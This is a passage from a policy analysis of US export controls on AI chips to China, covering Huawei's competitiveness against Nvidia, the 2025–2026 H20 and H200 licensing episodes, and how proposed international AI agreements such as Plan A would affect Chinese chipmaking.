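If a company sees a 10 percent chance of being cut off from Nvidia chips, Huawei's chips are worth the price only if the cut-off would cost the company at least 24 times what it planned to spend on chips. But the risk has been much higher than 10 percent. The US government cut off the best Nvidia chips on sale in China in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025. A company that plans several years ahead could reasonably put the chance above 50 percent, and then a delay that cost it a few hundred million dollars would be enough to justify buying from Huawei.

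Even so, a worried company can buy extra Nvidia chips early, which is cheaper than turning to Huawei, and those chips will keep working after a cut-off. DeepSeek reportedly bought extra Nvidia chips before earlier restrictions, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fear of American controls can therefore increase Nvidia's sales for a while.

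The state has reasons to prefer Huawei that don't affect the profits of the company buying the chips. Suppose a cut-off has a 25 percent chance of happening and would lose the company $500 million. The expected loss is $125 million, which leaves the company $115 million better off with Nvidia. But an order from Huawei would also give SMIC more practice, give CANN another user and reduce Washington's leverage over China. If those benefits are worth more than $115 million to the rest of the country, the government will want the company to buy from Huawei even though the company would still prefer Nvidia.

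Beijing can cover the extra cost of using Chinese chips or require companies to buy them. A requirement costs the government less, and companies no longer have to worry that a Chinese competitor will overtake them by buying Nvidia chips. But the requirement shifts the cost to Chinese AI companies, which get less computing power for their money while competing with foreign companies that face no such rule.

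The 3.4-fold gap with Nvidia's B300 overstates Huawei's disadvantage in China, because Chinese companies can't legally buy the B300 and the gap with older Nvidia chips is smaller. A company that mainly runs trained models, and so cares more about memory bandwidth, may choose Huawei even without a mandate, so mandates matter most for companies that train models.

Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, reached a similar conclusion about subsidies using a model of competition between foundries, estimated from industry data. In the model, the best subsidy is low when trade is unlikely to break down. By that logic, each new American restriction strengthens the case for subsidies in China, because it makes further restrictions seem more likely.

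### Did American controls cause the push?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted sales. The chipmakers Hua Hong and SMIC date from the 1990s and 2000, respectively. In 2014, the government set up the Big Fund and aimed to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. Between 2015 and 2023, mostly before the US controls of October 2022, Chinese capacity in some types of chip grew more than four times as fast as world demand, according to Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences*.

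But the controls did make self-sufficiency more urgent. Kyle Chan argues that China sharply stepped up its efforts in response to the first Trump administration's restrictions, which cut Huawei off from TSMC and China from EUV machines, and to the Biden administration's rules of 2022 and 2023. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* also concludes that American restrictions greatly accelerated an old policy. The size of the Big Fund's third round fits this account but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls. Demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, and Chinese investors would probably have put more money into them even without the controls.

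The behaviour of private companies is better evidence. In early 2024, after ten years of state investment, Chinese cloud companies still bought about 80 percent of their high-end AI chips from Nvidia. Harwit cites a forecast that this share would fall to 50 or 60 percent over five years. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025 range from 40 to 55 percent, so the fall probably took less than two years.

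Some Chinese companies use Chinese chips to train models as well as run them. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been inconceivable in October 2022. But the leading Chinese developers still mostly train on Nvidia chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how many of them responded to U.S. export controls by developing more efficient software and models. This efficiency helps them whether or not they use Chinese chips.

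Economists have measured the export controls' effect on trade more carefully than their effect on Chinese investment. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that after the controls, American suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers in general, not just those the government had targeted. Chinese companies then turned to other suppliers, some of them Chinese, according to a Lawfare summary of the Federal Reserve's research. Chinese suppliers therefore gained customers for products well beyond the restricted ones. But some of the business went to other foreign companies, and the study doesn't show how much of the added revenue Chinese suppliers invested.

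FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that well-chosen controls raise China's costs and delay its progress. Chinese chip output fell by 17 percent in early 2023, just after the October 2022 rules, according to the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*. The rules may not have caused the fall, because the chip industry was in a slump worldwide and most of that output was older chips that the rules didn't cover.

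ITIF, a think tank that often defends the interests of American technology companies, argues (2025) that controls give Chinese chipmakers a stronger incentive and a larger market. Brookings similarly predicted that scarcity would lead Huawei to invest more. Both arguments are compatible with FDD's, because controls can raise Chinese investment while reducing what each yuan achieves.

What Beijing would have done without any controls is less clear. IFP, another Washington think tank, expects Beijing to keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does. The processor guidelines support that view, since Beijing pushed Intel and AMD down the list while they were still free to sell ordinary office processors in China. So does the rule on state-funded data centres, which came after Washington had reopened sales of Nvidia's H20. But Beijing adopted both policies after years of American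 restrictions, so they may reflect how much the controls had already damaged its trust in American suppliers.

The controls probably led China to protect its AI chipmakers several years earlier than it otherwise would have. The controls mattered most for private companies, which had the least reason to stop buying Nvidia chips on their own.

### When stricter controls can speed up a rival

A game-theoretic model by Yoon, Oh and colleagues, published in *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management* in 2026, suggests that very strict controls can speed up a rival's innovation instead of slowing it, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari's summary doesn't give the model's assumptions. Any model with this result has to assume that the rival can develop a substitute and that its firms gain more from new customers than they lose from reduced access to foreign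 technology.

Such a reversal could happen as buyers compare Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. If Washington let Nvidia sell China only chips with half the B300's arithmetic per dollar, they would still offer 1.7 times as much per dollar as Huawei's, so buyers would stay with Nvidia and Huawei would gain little. If Washington lowered the limit below 29 percent of the B300's level, Huawei's chips would become the better deal and most of the demand would move to Huawei. A small tightening that crosses 29 percent would therefore help Huawei much more than a large one that stays above it.

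*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* (2024) puts China in a weaker position than the previous model does. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The United States moves first and uses its lead in chips to force difficult trade-offs on China. Moving first is valuable when the other side has only bad options, as China did when it had no substitute for Nvidia's chips, but it is less valuable once Huawei can offer one.

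What the controls cover determines whether the assumptions of a model like Yoon's hold. A ban on finished AI chips sends customers to Huawei without restricting supplies to its factories. A ban on memory or chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to serve those customers. Washington imposed both kinds of ban, and in 2026 the second kind has the stronger effect on production, because Huawei lacks the memory to fill its orders. More demand helps Huawei's suppliers finance new factories, but it will add few chips until those factories open.

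## Whether selling American chips to China slows its own industry

If a ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, resuming sales might win them back. The Trump administration has used this argument since July 2025 to defend exports of Nvidia's H20 and, later, its much faster H200. Critics think Beijing will build up its own chipmakers whatever Washington sells, so exports only give China more computing power. Neither side has much evidence from actual sales, because Beijing has let in very few of the H200s that Washington approved.

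### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", according to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that covers China. The stack is Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them, including CUDA. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had been making much the same argument to the White House.

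Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by VectorShift, an AI software company. If Nvidia took half of that market, Chinese suppliers would lose $25 billion a year, more than half of what the third round of China's chip fund raised in total. Fewer orders and users would also slow improvements in SMIC's yields and Huawei's CANN software.

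If Huawei were weaker in China, it would also compete less effectively abroad. It would have less money and fewer proven systems to offer as an alternative to American chips, which the administration wants the rest of the world to use for AI.

The argument is more persuasive if Washington keeps blocking exports of memory and chipmaking machines while allowing sales of finished chips. Huawei would then be short of both customers and supplies. Rhodium Group expected the administration to do this and noted that Nvidia would want the machine controls to stay, because they hold back its competitor. Toolmakers such as ASML make a similar argument for their own exports, saying that bans help Chinese toolmakers like Naura. But SMIC can use imported machines to make Huawei's chips, whereas finished Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's.

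### The case against

Opponents include McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations and analysts at FDD and at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They expect Beijing to go on funding Chinese chipmakers and reserving customers for them. On this view, H200s go into additional data centres and add to China's supply of Ascends instead of replacing them.

Even the H20, which is best at inference, could add capacity that China badly needs. Beijing wants AI in factories, logistics and almost every other industry, which will take a great deal of inference. Rhodium Group argued that supporters of selling the H20 overestimated Huawei's ability to meet that demand.

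Imports could also keep Chinese AI companies competitive while Huawei improved, and Beijing could shut Nvidia out once Huawei was ready. Huawei took a similar approach with its HarmonyOS phone software, which ran Android apps until developers had written enough native ones. In 2024 it launched a version without Android. Huawei is now reportedly working on software that would run CUDA-based models on its Ascend chips. If that works well, Chinese developers could keep using CUDA for years without being tied to Nvidia's hardware, which would make the addiction Lutnick described easy to end.

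Chinese companies' reliance on Nvidia gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut them off, but they won't rely on Nvidia unless they expect it to keep supplying them. Washington had already cut them off three times by the time Lutnick spoke.

### Fixed and rising limits

How much business Nvidia could win back depends on which chips Washington lets it sell. Under the Biden administration's policy, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place", the performance limit for chips sold to China stays fixed, and the US lead grows as American chips improve. The alternative is a "sliding scale", in which Washington raises the limit as Huawei's chips get better, so that Nvidia can always offer China a more attractive chip than Huawei can.

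If the limit on the speed of chips sold to China is fixed, those sales stop hurting Huawei once its own chips reach the limit. The table below gives speeds in H100-equivalents, and its last column assumes that Nvidia needs chips twice as fast as Huawei's to win customers. The factor of two is arbitrary, but any constant lead gives the same pattern.

| Huawei's newest chip | Its speed | H200's speed relative to it | Speed Nvidia needs for a twofold lead |
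|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 0.5 | 2× | 1 (an H200) |
| Ascend 960 (2027) | 1 | 1× | 2 (roughly a B200) |
| Ascend 970 (late 2028) | 2 | 0.5× | 4 (roughly twice a B200) |

If Washington kept the limit at the H200, Nvidia would lose its speed advantage in 2027. The Ascend 960DT should also have twice the H200's memory bandwidth. Nvidia would still have better software and far more chips to sell.

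If the limit kept rising, Nvidia could stay ahead, but each chip it sold would add more to China's computing power. A million H200s a year would provide 1 million H100-equivalents. A million chips fast enough to beat the Ascend 970 would provide 4 million, about four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2028 with Chinese memory.

The rising limit also rewards Beijing for supporting Huawei. If Washington relaxes its rules whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing's spending on Huawei can give China access to better American chips as well as better Chinese ones. Rhodium Group concluded that Chinese companies would therefore keep investing in both.

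The administration seems to be raising its limit on the performance of chips sold to China rather than keeping it fixed. The H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, well behind Huawei's 910C at 0.8. The H200 counts as 1.0, just ahead of the 910C.

### During the shortage and after it

Imports take sales from Huawei only if Huawei has chips it can't otherwise sell. Suppose Chinese suppliers can make *S*, imports are *M*, and Chinese companies want to buy *D* in total, all in H100-equivalents. If companies buy the imports first, Chinese suppliers lose

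*S* + *M* − *D*

in sales when this is positive, and nothing when it is negative.

As a hypothetical example, if Chinese companies want 4 million H100-equivalents and Chinese suppliers can make only 1 million, China could import up to 3 million without displacing any of those suppliers' sales. If demand later grows to 8 million and domestic capacity to 6 million, imports of 4 million would displace sales of 2 million domestic H100-equivalents, a third of what Chinese suppliers could make. The other 2 million imported would add to China's computing power.

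Huawei is clearly in the first situation in 2026, with a year-long queue and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On Epoch AI's baseline, the shortage could easily last until 2028. Imports might start to displace many Ascends around 2029 or 2030, if CXMT opens its new factories and improves its yields on time.

The timing weakens the argument that selling American chips to China would slow its industry. The H200 is better than Huawei's chips, but Huawei still sells every chip it makes. By the time Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, Nvidia would need to offer something much faster than the H200 to take Huawei's customers.

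Imports can still hurt Huawei during the shortage by limiting what it can charge. If they forced Huawei to undo its 60 percent price increase on the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, it would lose $3.8 billion in revenue, assuming an original price of $20,000 per chip. Beijing could cover that loss, which is only 8 percent of the chip fund's third round.

The effect on software may be larger. Companies want H200s mainly for training, where Huawei's CANN software is weakest and most needs demanding users. A team that trains on H200s doesn't help Huawei improve CANN for training, even if the same company runs its finished models on Ascends.

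Investment also depends on expected future demand. A memory factory that CXMT plans now will sell most of its output after 2028. If CXMT expected Nvidia to be selling freely in China by then, it might build less, even though it can now sell every stack of HBM it makes. But CXMT would have to believe that both governments would keep the market open for years, and nothing since 2022 has given it much reason to.

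### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of the H20 and chips of similar performance. The same day, it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. China had just put seven rare earths under export control. In July, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the White House had promised to license H20 sales.

The administration gave conflicting reasons for changing its mind. Lutnick suggested the reversal was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Officials now also said they had intended the ban as negotiating leverage from the start. Rhodium Group distinguishes such "transactional" controls from "foundational" ones, like those on chipmaking machines, which are meant to hold back China's industry regardless of trade talks. Chinese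 buyers can take a transactional control as a warning that Washington may cut off supplies over a dispute unrelated to chips.

In August 2025 the administration began to license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from them. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations, and at the end of July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip.

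The large orders never came. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, according to VectorShift, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Its total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). At an assumed price of $12,000 each, $50 million would have bought about 4,000 H20s, which together can do arithmetic roughly as fast as 600 H100s.

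These sales were far too small to slow Huawei down. But they undermined the assumption, which Rhodium Group had questioned in July, that Beijing would let Chinese companies choose the better product.

### Washington approves the H200

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20, and companies can train large models on it. The US government would take 25 percent of each sale. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it collects this as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to China. In January 2026 the administration changed its licensing policy so that officials could consider each H200 application individually, subject to security conditions.

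By May the US government had licensed sales to about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But China's National Development and Reform Commission also had to approve every purchase, and it approved almost none. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

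Trump's visit to Beijing in May didn't settle the matter. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described a split among Chinese officials. Those most concerned with security wanted American chips to be a stopgap at most. Others worried more about the shortage of computing power. Lee expected the number of chips Beijing let in, and the uses it allowed, to show which group was winning.

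Both groups seem to have got some of what they wanted. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This gives Nvidia training work, which Huawei's Ascend chips do worst, and protects Huawei's best market, inference.

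The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their remaining allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity for so many chips. With servers and cooling, an H200 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, so a million of them would need 1,300 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces.

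### The halt in November

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne noted that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that national security was changing the company's market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

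Kress also said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In August, Nvidia had told investors that its forecast for the quarter included no such sales. They made up only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter.

At an assumed $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion would correspond to about 80,000 H200s, but some of those may be in Hong Kong, so we can't tell from it how many reached the mainland. The 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at the same price, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter.

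That same week, Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export limits. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold equals the computing power of only about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling.

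The new rule stopping rentals fits badly with the argument for selling H200s. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers on CUDA, rented chips do that as well as exported ones, and Washington can have them switched off at any time, while an H200 in a Chinese data centre would keep working if relations broke down. Stopping rentals while allowing sales makes sense as a bargaining position or as a compromise between parts of the government, but it is hard to explain as a plan to make China dependent on American technology.

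The policy could change again quickly. Trump left for Asia the day the government issued the rule, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Some members of Congress want the power to review licences for chip sales to China.

### H200 imports and Huawei's output

The table compares different numbers of H200s, each worth one H100-equivalent, with the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

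| H200s | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | 20,000 | 2% |
| Possible total of Beijing's approvals, reported in July | Under 200,000 | Under 23% |
| Stored in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 | 68% |
| Maximum under US licences (ten companies, 100,000 each) | 1,000,000 | 114% |

If all the licensed chips had arrived, they would have more than doubled the computing power China could get from Huawei in a year. The chips that did arrive made little difference to the national total, though 10,000 H200s in one place are still useful for training.

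The H200s in Hong Kong would also help with China's worst shortage, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each chip comes with 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 600,000 of them contain about 85 million gigabytes. Beijing is therefore refusing nearly four times as much HBM as Epoch AI expected Chinese factories to supply to Huawei in 2026. That forecast was about 23 million gigabytes, and it now looks too high.

Less powerful Nvidia chips might matter more than the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with American export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which would cost $30 billion at $20,000 each. If Beijing lets the cards in, Nvidia will compete for inference, the market that Beijing wanted to keep for Chinese chips.

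### What the episode shows about dependence

Chinese AI companies still depend on Nvidia, at least for training. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip for a product two generations old. Higher memory prices may explain part of the increase, but buyers wouldn't pay so much if an Ascend could do the same job.

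This is evidence against the argument in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026) that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips had already taken the market. Nvidia does sell very little in China, but Chinese chips took its place while Beijing was holding back their competition, and Huawei can't yet fill its own orders.

The Chinese government depends much less on American chips than Chinese companies do. It was willing to leave 600,000 chips in warehouses during a severe shortage, so Washington can't gain much by threatening to withhold chips. Lutnick's plan relied on what the companies wanted, and Beijing overruled them.

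Beijing's refusal of H200s also offers some support for the other half of his argument. It suggests that Chinese officials, like supporters of the sales, believe imports could weaken Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. But they may have had other reasons, such as fear of another cut-off or a wish to gain leverage in trade talks. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS, writing in DigiChina, pointed out that buying H200s also means relying on Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, and that Beijing may find this even harder to accept than relying on Nvidia.

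As long as Beijing controls how many American chips come in, it can admit them where China has no good substitute and block them where they would compete with Huawei's Ascend chips. Imports would then add computing power and displace very few Chinese chips, as opponents of the sales predict. Sales would slow China's industry only if Beijing misjudged how many chips to admit or gave in to companies that want more.

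This evidence doesn't show how large sales of American chips would affect China's industry. Huawei's orders, prices and market share in 2026 reflect a year when Nvidia was almost absent from China, and there is no similar year with large imports for comparison. Too few H200s arrived to affect Huawei's sales, and they came during a shortage, when even a much larger number might have had little effect. H20 sales are no better as a test, because the companies bought so few.

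A real test would require China to import several hundred thousand American chips a year, and to keep importing them after CXMT can supply enough memory. If imports were slowing the industry, Huawei would no longer have buyers waiting for its chips and would have to cut its prices. SMIC and CXMT would postpone new factories, and fewer teams would try to train models on Ascends. If Beijing replaced the lost revenue and the factories opened on schedule, the opponents of chip sales would have been right.

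## How an agreement could slow or speed Chinese chipmaking

Sales of finished chips affect Chinese chipmakers mainly by taking their customers. A broader agreement between Washington and Beijing could also change what Chinese factories can buy and how much they may produce. Access to foreign memory, machines or repairs would probably help China make competitive chips in large numbers sooner, while a cap on production would delay this, as would convincing Chinese investors that China no longer needed a domestic supply. One deal could both speed and slow Chinese chipmaking, because Beijing is likely to want something in return for accepting limits.

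### What Beijing has asked for

The two governments have mostly negotiated over trade. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, according to Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy organisation, described China's priorities as trade, technology and Taiwan. Beijing wanted Washington to ease its high-tech export controls, while Washington sought assurances about rare earths, as well as sales of beef, soybeans and Boeing aircraft. NCAFP thought a comprehensive agreement was unlikely.

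In 2025 Beijing asked specifically for looser export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Washington still had its ban in place in November 2026. By then it had allowed exports of chip-design software, Nvidia's H20 chip and then the H200. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* reports that Trump sidelined officials who wanted strict export controls, but that he seems to have accepted the need to protect America's lead in computing power. The H200 is two generations old, so selling it reduces that lead less than selling Nvidia's newest chips would. Allowing exports of HBM and chipmaking machines would be a bigger concession, because they increase what China can make for itself.

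### Memory, machines and repairs

Legal imports of HBM would raise Huawei's output fastest. If Washington let China import seven million 24-gigabyte stacks, as many as Samsung shipped just before the ban, Huawei could make about 930,000 Ascend 950DTs, assuming each chip uses 144 gigabytes and a fifth of the packages fail. Those chips would add about 470,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. SMIC could probably supply the logic dies, since at Morgan Stanley's assumed yields they would take fewer than 5,000 wafers a month for a year.

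The same HBM imports would hurt CXMT. Huawei would have little reason to buy CXMT's low-yielding HBM3E while Samsung's was available, so CXMT would have fewer orders to learn from. A concession on HBM would give Huawei more chips immediately, but it might delay China's ability to make them without foreign memory. Beijing could limit the damage by reserving some of Huawei's orders for CXMT, much as it has tried to reserve inference for Chinese processors.

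Looser export controls would let China import machines that add lasting chipmaking capacity. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese chip factories have instructions to buy half of their tools from Chinese manufacturers. Under that quota, they would probably import the tools that Chinese manufacturers can't supply, above all lithography machines. The Chinese toolmaker Naura would keep much of its business, but Aishengna, which makes China's new immersion DUV machines, would be more exposed to foreign competition, because SMIC has less reason to spend factory time on an unproven machine when it can buy a proven one.

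American Affairs, a US policy journal, expected growing pressure on Chinese toolmakers and factories to use more domestic tools in commercial production. It said this pressure came increasingly from competition with the United States in AI and the need to replace Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A deal that eased this competition might weaken the pressure, even if it didn't mention tools.

Allowing repairs would be a smaller concession than selling machines, because Chinese factories already get many repairs. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China for the US Congress, found that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories maintain restricted machines. A promise to leave those gaps open would add few chips immediately, but it would protect SMIC's existing capacity. It would also be easier to reverse, because foreign governments could stop the repairs if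 Beijing broke the agreement.

IFP recommends that Washington strengthen controls on American and allied chipmaking machines to gain time and leverage while it develops ways to verify an AI agreement. If Washington gave up these controls in an ordinary trade deal, it would have less to offer later in exchange for limits on AI chips.

### Would a deal weaken the motive to invest?

A reliable supply of American chips would make Chinese ones harder to justify commercially. In the earlier example of a company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei, if a deal lowered the chance of a cut-off from 50 to 10 percent, the loss from a cut-off would have to be five times as large to justify buying from Huawei.

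Chipmakers, though, can only plan around a deal if they expect it to last as long as their investments. The second Beijing factory that CXMT is considering would probably produce little before 2029, so a one-year truce gives its investors almost no information about their future market. An agreement with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year would have a 59 percent chance of lasting five years, and one with an 80 percent chance would have only a 33 percent chance. At the lower odds, many investors would reasonably build the factory anyway, and the Chinese government would have even more reason to want it built.

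The prospect of a deal could also increase investment for a while. If negotiators based each country's quota on its existing factories, China would gain by building more of them before the talks began. A government that expected the agreement to collapse would want spare capacity too.

### Joint control under Plan A

Governments could limit what happens to new chips without closing the factories that make them. Plan A, an agreement proposed in *AI 2040*, takes this approach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. Its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo.

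Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how the United States and China would tell the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. Each government could send auditors and inspectors to check compliance, so Americans could inspect SMIC and follow its chips out of the factory.

The two governments would also trace the chips that companies had already sold. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. Investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, by the plan's estimate. Old and new chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each side could monitor what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that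 many of the essential systems don't exist yet.

SMIC could keep growing under these rules. In an online discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project said it would rather AI improve through more computing power than through better algorithms. Governments can count chips and destroy them if necessary, but they can't take back an idea once it has spread. Plan A therefore restricts chipmakers much less than it restricts AI researchers.

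The main limit on China would be its share of the world's computing power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would lock in "a bit of a compute advantage" in return for giving up its lead in algorithms, since both countries would have to publish their AI research. He left the size of the advantage to negotiators. One rough guide is the AI Futures Project's assumption, reported in EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, that China would have 11 percent of global AI computing power in 2026 and about 16 percent by the end of the decade.

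It would be years before a quota of that size restrained Chinese factories. The Plan A scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in existence at the start of 2029, and 16 percent of that would be 32 million. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would make no more than about 3 million from 2026 through 2028 unless it found much more foreign memory. China would have to import most of its quota or leave most of it unfilled. If the agreement allowed those imports, it would remove a commercial reason to expand Chinese production. If it didn't, Chinese chipmakers could keep building as fast as their memory supplies allowed.

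Another part of the plan would make Chinese-made chips less useful as insurance. To stop either side from racing ahead if the deal collapsed, Kokotajlo suggests that each new chip should need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. The United States could then switch off a new Ascend chip by withholding the codes, even if every part of it was Chinese. He also suggests that China build its new data centres in a country such as Canada, and the United States in one such as Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them with less risk of a wider war.

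If the agreement left chip factories intact, they could still replace the chips that the two sides destroyed, and the country with more factories would rebuild its supply faster. China would then have less reason to make chips at home for everyday use, but a strong reason to keep factories that could make them if the agreement collapsed.

### Ten more years for Chinese factories

Plan A forecasts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. These dates matter for Chinese chips because the argument that China can't catch up depends on it having little time. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders will probably realise at some point that America's computing power will keep it ahead for the foreseeable future, and that they don't have decades to change this. A reply in the online discussion similarly argued that China's disadvantage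 in computing power was too large, and the time too short, for its stronger industrial capacity to make up the difference.

The scenario's timing implies that Chinese chipmaking could become competitive at scale before superintelligence only if a deal delayed superintelligence, even though the deal might do nothing to improve Chinese factories. The AI Futures Project expects China to begin producing immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That would be too late for a race that ends in 2030, but a ten-year delay would leave China several years to use the machines before 2040. America's lead would then depend much more on the share set in the agreement.

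Plan A might also improve China's chipmaking prospects. Chinese AI developers would catch up once American companies had to publish their methods, and by the mid-2030s both countries would have AI systems as capable as top human experts. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year as early as 2032 or 2033. If anything close to this happened, Chinese engineers working on EUV mirrors and light sources would have AI help that ASML never had. The 11 years ASML needed to get from a test chip to mass production would then no longer be a useful guide to how long China would take.

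Growth that fast may be unrealistic for chip factories. One participant in the discussion, who had worked in industrial plants, argued that even very capable robots would need years to get new factories running because of permits, raw materials and logistics. If so, Chinese chipmaking would benefit more from the ten extra years than from advanced AI.

### A stricter draft from 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits that would do more to reduce demand for chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead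 the coalition that enforced the agreement.

The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would ban repeating that run. The coalition would track new AI chips from production onwards and locate those already in use. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. By Epoch AI's measure, 32 of Huawei's Ascend 950s would reach that limit, and one of its CloudMatrix systems would be about 19 times the limit.

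China already has enough computing power for every training run that the agreement would allow. A thousand H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its top speed in a common 16-bit format. One Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascends, could in theory do it in a week. More or better chips wouldn't let a Chinese company train a larger model, so it would want them only to serve more users. Huawei's chips are already best at that work, so China would have much less need to match Nvidia.

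The proposal also includes export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. The effect on China would depend on whether these controls applied between coalition members. If they did, SMIC would still lack EUV machines, and Beijing would still want its own. If they applied only to outsiders, China could join the coalition and gain access to machines it can't buy today. It might then abandon some of its most expensive research, but its factories would improve much faster.

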